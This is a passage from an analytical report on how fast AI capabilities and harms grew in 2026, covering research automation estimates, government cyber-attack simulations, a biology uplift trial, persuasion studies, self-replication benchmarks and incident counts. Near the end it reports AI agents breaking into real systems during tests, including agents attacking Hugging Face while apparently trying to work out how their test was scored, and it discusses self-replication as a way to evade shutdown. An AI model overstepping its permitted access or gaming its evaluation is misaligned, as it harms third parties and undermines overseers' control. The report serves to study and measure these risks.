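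Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between capabilities and safety research. So the public doesn't know whether safety research is getting a similar share of resources while capabilities research speeds up. METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a role with Anthropic and declined a job offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

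### From lines of code to the speed of progress

Much of the public argument about automation uses figures that measure different things. Code volume is how much code staff produce. Individual uplift is how much more useful research each person does with AI than without it. The pace of progress is how quickly a company's models improve, which also depends on compute and on whether the research produces anything useful.

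Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day as in earlier years, but called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. A METR note by Thomas Kwa (2026), with which some of his colleagues disagree, worked out what the figure might imply.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time writing code and the other half thinking, reading and discussing results. In a standard economic model, their output is the square root of the product of code and other work. If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

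Model development also needs compute for experiments. Kwa borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the overall pace of research is proportional to

(individual uplift)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45.

With compute fixed, an individual uplift of 2.8 multiplies the overall pace by about 1.8. The table shows the results of the same formula for four starting figures.

| Starting figure | Individual uplift | Overall pace |
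|---|---|---|
| Eight times as much code | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| The same, if AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| A fourfold gain that staff reported in a March 2026 survey | 4 times | 2.1 times |
| A twelvefold gain that staff reported in October 2026 | 12 times | 3.9 times |

The answer in the first row depends little on how easily coding can replace other research work. If coding is a poor substitute, researchers spend the time they save on other work. They might then produce eight times as much code by spending only 17% of their time on coding, at 23 times their former speed. If coding is a good substitute, they might produce the same amount by spending 83% of their time on it, at only 4.8 times their former speed. Kwa's estimate of individual uplift is between 2.75 and 2.91 in both cases.

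The quality of the code matters more. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when allowed to use AI, and the second row of the table uses a central estimate from that range. Researchers may also use AI to write programs they would never have thought worth writing by hand. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the changes that recent AI agents had written for one popular benchmark, even though those changes passed the tests. Kwa allows for such problems by settling on an individual uplift of about 2.5.

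How much AI helps an individual researcher also varies by task. Tom's Hardware reports that in a recurring Anthropic test, Mythos Preview made training code run about 52 times as fast, compared with about 3 times for a model from May 2025. If a researcher spent a tenth of their time making code faster and AI reduced that time to zero, they would be only about 11% more productive. Faster code can free up compute for more experiments, but only if the code the company actually uses to train its models is similarly inefficient.

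### Staff reports of twelvefold productivity

In October, Anthropic staff reported that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express notes that this was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the result as very loose evidence, partly because it came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji.

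In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a more formal staff survey. Anthropic had used the survey to help argue that its models could not automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the wording of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, but agreed on other grounds that the risk was very low.

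People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%, which shows that feeling faster is poor evidence of being faster. The trial does not show that Anthropic's staff are slower with AI in 2026. As Kwa points out, some of the developers were inexperienced with the tools, and the tools have improved enormously since then.

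The twelvefold figure also seems too high for individual uplift. By Greenblatt's formula, it would make overall progress about 3.9 times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range. If AI assistance to researchers were the only cause of a 1.9-fold increase in pace, the same formula would put individual uplift at about 3.2. Staff may well be 12 times faster at some tasks, particularly ones they would not have attempted without AI.

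Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a similar objection to the fourfold figure from March. Taken literally, a fourfold uplift would mean that staff got as much done in one hour with AI as they would in four hours without it, if they didn't get tired. The gain would have to cover meetings, writing and thinking as well as coding. The author thought this very unlikely, and would have expected far faster AI progress if it were true.

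### Anthropic's changing view of its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development closely by the time it reaches that threshold. Its public position on whether it had reached the threshold changed quickly during 2026.

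In April, Anthropic said in the system card for Mythos Preview that AI was "well short" of causing a sustained doubling in the company's overall pace. By August, in a risk report summarised by Benzinga (2026), it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. It was also less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

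A private version of the August report was more cautious. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

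METR published a second document on 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In it, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In September, Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling of the pace of research in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. According to thezvi, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times there. On 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic judged that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to have in future. A company that needs months to improve its security has good reason to act before it is certain that a threshold has been met. But because the decision relied on expected models, it does not independently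 confirm that AI had already doubled the pace of research.

Whether AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic depends partly on whether the baseline is the old pace or the pace the company would have now without AI. METR's best guesses are that progress is twice as fast as before and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI has sped up its research by a factor of about 1.7. For AI to make research twice as fast as it would otherwise be, with the same 80% share, total progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old pace. This difference may help explain why Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold while the company was more hesitant.

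### Real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam thinks benchmark trends, including AECI, greatly overstate how close AI is to doing research on its own. His evidence comes from everyday use of AI at work. In September, OpenAI published its agents' monthly success rates from January to July on internal tasks of different lengths. Google published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it announced Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI extended its data in November.

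Naam calculates that Google's models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes, and OpenAI's on tasks of about 16 minutes. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam adjusted it for tasks that may have been ambiguous or impossible, and for faults in the agents' tools. Converting ECI scores into METR time horizons still gives much longer estimates, about nine hours for OpenAI's models (33 times Naam's figure) and about six hours for Google's (41 times).

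Part of the gap arises because METR's human times are for generally skilled people, and a specialist who already knows a project may be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for the full factor of ten reduces the gap from 33-fold to about threefold at OpenAI, and from 41-fold to about fourfold at Google. The rest may arise because real work is messy.

Naam also finds that the gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal tasks rose much more slowly than METR's extrapolated trend. This slower growth is stronger evidence against rapid automation than the low horizon itself, because exponential growth can overcome a fixed gap fairly soon. If horizons doubled every four months in both settings, a 33-fold gap would put real research tasks only about 20 months behind the benchmark. The delay gets longer if the horizon on real tasks grows more slowly.

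Company records are harder to compare across models than benchmark results. METR gives every model the same tasks, while employees choose what to delegate and may try harder tasks as the models improve. An AI system could therefore get much better at 16-minute tasks while its measured horizon in company records stayed at 16 minutes. Naam's adjustments for impossible requests and faulty tools do not correct for this.

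AI with a short horizon can still greatly increase productivity. Suppose a researcher's work consists of tasks that take 16 minutes by hand, and AI completes 80% of them. The researcher spends two minutes describing each task and two minutes checking the result, and does the failed ones by hand. The average time per task is 4 minutes plus a fifth of 16, or 7.2 minutes, so the researcher works about 2.2 times as fast. METR similarly reports that staff at Anthropic attributed the acceleration there mainly to AI assistance rather than to AI working alone, and said that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

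Both companies that publish detailed figures on automation say their research still involves a lot of human work. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can work under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. A success rate that includes such tasks shows how useful AI is to a researcher, but it doesn't measure how often AI could replace one.

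Anthropic's research-automation index comes closer to measuring how much AI replaces human work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an outside check would be valuable. The index also does not measure how much faster research has become. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and made no difference to the rest, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to supervise it.

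METR and Naam are mostly looking at different companies, so both may be right. Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing less than OpenAI about success on real tasks. METR's strongest evidence is about how fast Anthropic's models are improving, while Naam's is about how much OpenAI's and Google's agents can reliably do on their own. AI can speed up research considerably while people still choose the experiments and correct the mistakes, but an intelligence explosion would probably require AI to take over much of that work.

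### Signs of a stronger or weaker loop

Another year of progress at 29 AECI points would mean that AI, or whatever else caused the acceleration, was having a steady effect. It would not show that the feedback loop was strengthening. A strengthening loop should make the annual rate keep rising, even if staff numbers and compute grow no faster than before. A return towards 15 points would suggest that the benefits of AI assistance were running out, or that the acceleration had mostly been a one-off.

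One unusually good year would not be enough to show that the rate had changed. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to a current rate of 23 to 43 points a year, so a gain of 40 points in one year could be consistent with no change. Researchers would need results from several new models on tests hard enough to leave room for improvement. They would also need the date each model became available inside the company, since a delayed public release can hide months of progress.

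Horizons on real tasks would show whether AI was becoming more independent. If OpenAI's 16-minute horizon doubled every four months, it would reach about two hours within a year. Changes in what employees delegate could distort the trend, so a company could keep a fixed set of past research tasks, withhold their solutions from training, and test every new model on them. It could also report how many long tasks AI completed without human help. If horizons stayed short while code volume kept rising, AI would be making researchers busier without getting much closer to replacing them.

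Records of experiments could reveal a bottleneck. If researchers ran five times as many experiments but found no more improvements worth keeping, the limit would likely be the quality of their ideas. The limit would be compute if they had promising ideas but waited longer to test them. METR asked about such bottlenecks at Anthropic, but the public would need regular figures to see whether the bottlenecks were getting worse.

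The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, but METR found that it could not run another because developers preferred to use AI. A laboratory could run a trial without asking anyone to give up AI by randomly choosing which teams received a new model a few weeks early. Reviewers who did not know which teams had the model could then judge how much useful research each team had done. If each new model produced a larger gain over its predecessor than the last one had, the feedback loop would probably be getting stronger.

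## Controlled tests of dangerous abilities

Evaluators test dangerous abilities directly because a model that writes good code may still be unable to break into a company's network, and one that answers hard biology questions may be little help in a laboratory. They run these tests in closed environments, often with the model's safeguards switched off. The results differ greatly between dangers. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended network. By November, OpenAI's newest model was completing a much harder attack on every attempt. In the largest public laboratory trial, however, AI made no clear difference to how many novices finished the work.

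### Doubling times for cyber tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short, self-contained problems, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in one system. Like METR, it estimates a time horizon, here at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Over two years, the horizon would grow 8-fold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second.

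Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* from May 2026. AISI could not tell whether these scores were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

The tests were also becoming too easy. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so its time horizon could have been far longer than AISI could measure. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

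The earlier acceleration looks better supported. Leaving out any single model keeps the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A separate study by Lyptus Research used different tasks, ten security professionals and a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the study's doubling times as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

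### A simulated attack with 32 steps

Real attacks require many actions in a row. AISI built a simulation called The Last Ones, in which a model has to take over a small corporate network in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first complete success, in April 2026. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

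Steady progress can produce this kind of sudden success. Suppose the steps are independent, a model has the same chance of completing each one, and its attempt ends at the first failure. Its chance of finishing all 32 steps is then its chance of completing one step, raised to the 32nd power.

| Reliability per step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
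| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

An improvement from 80% to 90% barely changes the last column, but an improvement from 95% to 98% takes success from occasional to an even chance.

The averages for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview correspond to reliabilities of about 95.3% and 97.6%. At those rates, Opus 4.6 should have finished about 21% of its attempts and Mythos Preview about 46%. Both did somewhat worse, perhaps because some steps are harder than others, but with only ten attempts each, the difference could be due to luck.

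The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts but Cooling Tower in only 3 of 10. By the same formula, those success rates imply about 98% reliability per step in the first simulation and 84% in the second.

### The earlier dispute over emergent abilities

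AI researchers argued about the same effect in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected many tasks, including arithmetic problems, on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities behaved this way, tests of small models would give no warning of them.

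Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a five-digit answer counts only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3%, and one that gets each right 90% of the time scores 59%. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave partial credit, the same models improved smoothly. They also found that over 92% of the apparent jumps on one large benchmark occurred under two strict scoring rules.

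Later work found that scoring does not explain every sudden jump in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance level until their error at predicting text fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) showed that some jumps can still be predicted. Extra training on a task makes the jump appear in weaker models, and on some tasks Snell and colleagues used this to forecast the jump for models trained with up to four times as much compute.

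A half-finished attack may be of little use to an attacker, so harm can jump even when skill grows smoothly. But an evaluator who counts completed steps can anticipate the jump. Opus 4.6 had never finished The Last Ones, yet its average of 16 steps showed that it was getting close.

### The hardened network

AISI spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It represents the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted route for the attacker, and its defences follow much of the standard advice. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

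On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved the test in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The typical cost of a success fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the typical time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4.

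Another evaluator found a smaller difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra than the change from no successes to only successes, which looks like a discontinuity. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on a set of complete attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. On a test that involves finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, success rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge at the top difficulty level.

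Repeated tries could reconcile these results. Suppose an attack has 32 obstacles, and the older model gets past each one on 27% of its tries and the newer one on 59%. If each model gets ten independent tries at every obstacle, the older one completes the attack about 25% of the time and the newer one more than 99% of the time. When failed tries carry no penalty, doubling a model's success rate per try can make it almost certain to complete the attack.

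In a defended network, failures can expose the attacker. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. Suppose the two models can try as often as they like, but each failed try has a 5% chance of alerting defenders, who then stop the attack. Because that small risk applies to every failure, the older model would succeed only about 2% of the time and the newer one about 34%.

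Some evidence suggests AI attackers are easy to detect. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* describes research by the security company Horizon3, in which 21 AI models fell for decoys such as fake login details 78.5% of the time, versus 37% for human hackers. But Horizon3 published this in June, before either Astra model came out, and security companies have a commercial interest in such findings.

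Zero Energy was also easier than a real target because its builders had turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons and the simulated company used no cloud services. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, by Mathur, quotes AISI's admission that a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether they could have got in from outside. However, AISI expects that bigger budgets, better tools or a human guide would improve the results.

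The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Many real networks are less secure than the simulated one in the test. But the NCSC said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

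The NCSC also estimated the adaptation buffer for this ability at four to six months, which is how far models that anyone can download trail the best ones. It therefore expects downloadable models to have cyber skills comparable to Astra's during 2027. Their users could remove safeguards like those OpenAI applies to its public versions.

Evaluators have struggled to keep up with these changes too. Curs de Guvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress in 2026 outran AISI's forecasts, even though AISI kept raising them. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, about the same time that separated Mythos Preview from GPT-6 Astra. A test that took as long to build as the models took to pass it could give little advance warning.

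OpenAI's cybersecurity risk ratings for its models rose over the same period. The company rates a model "Critical" if it can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". Before Astra's release, it said it could not rule out "Critical", and it later gave both Astra models that rating. AISI said its results supported the decision.

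### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Models' scores on written biology questions have risen much faster than their demonstrated usefulness in the laboratory. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on a set of biology questions from AISI and 48% on a chemistry set. By late 2025, the best models far outscored them in biology and were improving quickly in chemistry. But many laboratory skills are hard to put into words, and a novice may not know what to ask.

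*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory skills that have both legitimate and harmful uses. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices were randomly assigned to carry out a series of laboratory tasks either with AI models or with the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that chance could easily produce.

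Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, a standard approximation gives a wide 95% interval for the effect of AI, from a decrease of about 9 percentage points in the success rate to an increase of about 6. An increase of 6 points would almost double the internet group's success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had.

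Results for the separate tasks were slightly more favourable to AI. The researchers pooled them and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. If the 1.4-fold gain were real and applied to each of three tasks in a row, it would make completing all three about 2.7 times as likely. A modest effect per task could therefore matter for a long procedure.

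The trial rules out the idea that mid-2025 models made complex laboratory work easy for beginners. It gives no growth rate, because it measured one generation of models once. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* makes a stronger claim about the same period, that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. Both could be right if AI helps with particular tasks but rarely enables a beginner to complete a whole sequence of them.

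In July 2025, while this trial was under way, OpenAI applied its "High" biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". However, the company judged that the model had not reached its higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

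Anthropic's judgement doesn't contradict the trial, because a well-resourced group has trained staff who can use advice that a novice can't. The models Anthropic judged were also about a year newer than those in the trial. But a threshold decision is weak evidence of how fast the danger is growing, since a company may act because it is uncertain, because its tests have become too easy or because the model has improved.

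The trial also gave participants a working laboratory and supplies, so it did not test whether they could get materials and equipment, the obstacle that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is a different kind of danger because it doesn't require a long chain of successes. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and the University of Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

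If AI replaced those canvassers and held the same number of conversations, donations would roughly triple. A threefold gain at each of the 32 steps in a cyberattack would have a far larger effect. The greater concern with persuasion is the number of conversations, because a campaign can run thousands of copies of a model for less than the cost of hiring thousands of canvassers. Harm could therefore rise quickly when people start using such systems at scale, even if the models stay the same.

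A model's training and instructions also affect its persuasiveness more than its size does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive and different instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive, while larger models and personalised messages had smaller effects. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A political campaign could therefore make its system more persuasive without waiting for a new generation of AI.

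Experiments probably overstate the effect in daily life. Their participants have agreed to a conversation, whereas most people can ignore a political message. Opponents can also use AI to argue the other side.

### Self-replication and the question of motive

An AI system that could copy itself to other computers and keep running there would be much harder to shut down. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI, tests four parts of this ability: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's files, installing them on new computers and staying in operation. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models tested. In 15 of the families, it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it had that chance in nine families.

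Counting one success in ten tries as a pass makes a model look more reliable than it is. A model with a 7% chance of success on each independent try has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The models also had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running, and the researchers concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time.

The success rate on AISI's self-replication tests rose from about 5% for the best models of 2023 to 60% for those of 2025, according to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By then AISI had tested more than 30 leading models across several kinds of danger. The 32-step arithmetic suggests that a complete escape could remain rare for some time and then become feasible quite suddenly, because a system has to succeed at every stage.

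Testers also tell the model what to do, so these tests measure whether it could copy itself or attack a network, but not whether it would try without instructions. The attack on Hugging Face showed that a model may attack an outside target during a test. The tests don't measure how many people would want to misuse such abilities either.

Rare behaviour is especially hard to find in advance. Suppose a model attempts to replicate itself, without being asked, in one run in ten million. An evaluator who examined 10,000 runs would have a 0.1% chance of seeing an attempt. If customers then started 100 million runs a week, the model would make about ten attempts every week.

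## Harm and adoption recorded in the world

Records of harm from AI cover only what someone noticed and reported, whereas tests measure what a system could do. In the main public database of AI incidents, the yearly total has grown by about 55% a year, and that growth does not seem to be speeding up. By contrast, AI had little visible effect on British cyberattack statistics until September 2026, when attackers suddenly began using AI agents much more. Jobs are changing more slowly, and it is unclear how much of that change AI has caused.

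### Two counts of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, which started in 2020, collects cases in which an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm. Human editors review every submission. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, reports 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The yearly total stayed below 100 until 2022.

The incident count rose by 56% in 2024, according to RockCyber's *AI Incident and Benchmark Trends* (2026), a company blog post that cites the previous AI Index. It rose by 55% in 2025. At that rate it doubles about every 19 months. Two years of nearly equal percentage growth look exponential rather than superexponential. Most public tests show that capability growth sped up in 2024, but growth in the incident count has not visibly sped up.

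The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, keeps a larger and looser count. In the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident. (This differs from both the hazard rate and the IPCC's use of "hazard".)

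Language models that search the news for AI incidents added about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. That is about 4,000 a year, or 11 times the AI Incident Database's total. Stanford HAI reports a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026.

Later figures are harder to interpret because the OECD's running total includes hazards, while Stanford HAI's monthly figures cover only incidents. The OECD total was about 18,547 when its newest entry was from 21 October 2026, and about 18,935 when its newest was from 10 November. That is about 580 new entries a month, but some of the apparent steep rise could come from counting hazards.

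### How reporting bends the curve

Recorded incidents can rise even if harm doesn't. Suppose 1,000 AI incidents happen every year, and the share that reaches a database rises from 15% to 23% and then to 36%. The database would record 150, 230 and then 360 incidents, almost exactly the pattern from 2023 to 2025.

Media attention to AI has grown. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* notes that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more coverage. That share can fall without AI becoming safer, because new products and share sales also add to AI news. Journalists can also lose interest in a harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that some receive a shrinking share of the coverage. A common type of scam could therefore keep growing after journalists stopped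 reporting it.

Editors also affect the count by choosing what to research. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026. The database had added 108 in the three months to January and, judging by its numbering, 109 in the next three. But Daniel Atherton, who writes the roundups, had noticed fake videos in Kosovo's election and searched local news for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo. Without those 15, the increase over the previous three months is 22% instead of 36%.

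Late entries could instead hide an acceleration, because the most recent year is usually the least complete. More than 30 of the incidents in the same batch happened in 2025, and one dates from 2021. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) warns that the database's figures for past years keep changing.

Duplicates are a bigger problem for the OECD. Its monitoring software adds articles to an existing event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become separate events. The monitor lists an OpenAI agent's break-in to an Australian government website as an incident dated 10 November 2026. The break-in happened in June, and the November news was that Australia planned an AI regulator. Long-running stories can produce several such entries, so the count partly reflects how long the press covers a story.

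The OECD's categories are also very broad. In November 2026, its monitor listed Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts as a hazard, along with a German official's forecast of job losses over 15 years. In an incident from the same week, Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which he later recovered. The OECD also changed its classification method in November 2024 and has been applying the new one to older entries, so comparisons across that date need care.

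Neither yearly total accounts for severity. The AI Incident Database has one entry for a $13,000 extortion scam in Washington and one for a platform that scam networks used to make $75 million. If criminals moved from many small scams to a few large ones, the number of incidents would fall while people lost more money.

A survey of companies avoids some of these problems because it doesn't rely on the news. In two successive years, Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked organisations outside China about AI incidents. In both years, 8% reported at least one. Among those affected, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Incidents may have become more frequent at affected organisations, or detection may have improved.

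### Harm per use

Total harm is the number of uses multiplied by the average harm per use. If robotaxi crashes double while robotaxis drive four times as far, crashes per mile fall by half. Atherton's roundup includes 18 incidents with vehicles, robots and other physical systems. Without the distance driven or the hours of operation, readers can't tell from such a list whether the machines are getting safer.

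Estimates of AI use vary greatly. ComplexDiscovery, summarising the AI Index, reports that 88% of surveyed organisations use AI and that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years. The share of American firms telling the US Census Bureau that they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) and *AI and Employment* (economist Alex Tabarrok, August 2026). The Census figures are better for measuring growth because the question stayed the same.

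An increase from 18% to 22% in eight months is about 35% a year. If AI use grew by 35% while incidents grew by 55%, incidents per use would rise by about 15%. But firms that already have AI may use it more each year. If each of them used it 50% more, incidents per use would fall by about 23%. AI companies have the usage data needed to tell which is right. (The Census and incident figures also cover different places and periods, so this is only an illustration.)

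Forecasts also depend on whether harm grows through new adopters or through more harm per use. The share of firms using AI can grow only about 4.5-fold from 22% before every firm uses it. Growth in harm from new adopters must therefore slow eventually, like an S-curve, but harm per use could keep growing even after every firm uses AI.

The kinds of harm recorded are also changing. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify entries in the AI Incident Database, the share of incidents caused by weak or unreliable AI has fallen since 2021, and the share people caused on purpose has grown every year. Better AI may reduce accidents per use while making each deliberate misuse more damaging. But a surge in fraud would shrink the share of accidents even if their number stayed constant.

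### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents broke into real systems without any criminal directing them. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare portal belonging to Australia's health department. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

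On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches during tests.

The apparent jump from no known cases before spring to several within months partly reflects the timing of disclosures. Anthropic reported its first three cases two weeks after Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems, and at least one of the three was already months old. Companies had more reason to search their records after July, and earlier break-ins may have gone unnoticed because nobody looked.

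The number of break-ins also depends on the number of test runs. Suppose one run in 100,000 ends in a break-in. A company that makes 10,000 runs a month would expect one every ten months. At 200,000 runs a month, it would expect two a month, even though its agents were no more likely to cause harm on each run. A rising rate per run would be more worrying, because it would mean newer agents were more inclined to break out of tests or better at it.

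Companies can prevent some of these accidents by configuring their tests properly. In a Daily Maverick opinion article, an AI researcher cautions against extrapolating from the Hugging Face attack, because the test had reduced safeguards. But slow adoption by customers doesn't delay these accidents, so they may follow capability more closely than most other harms do.

### Attacks on purpose

Britain's NCSC publishes yearly figures for all serious cyberattacks, whether or not they involve AI. The table combines NCSC totals reported in Cybernews' *Empty shelves and stalled production lines* and ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*.

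| Year to 31 August | Reports received | Cases needing NCSC support | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
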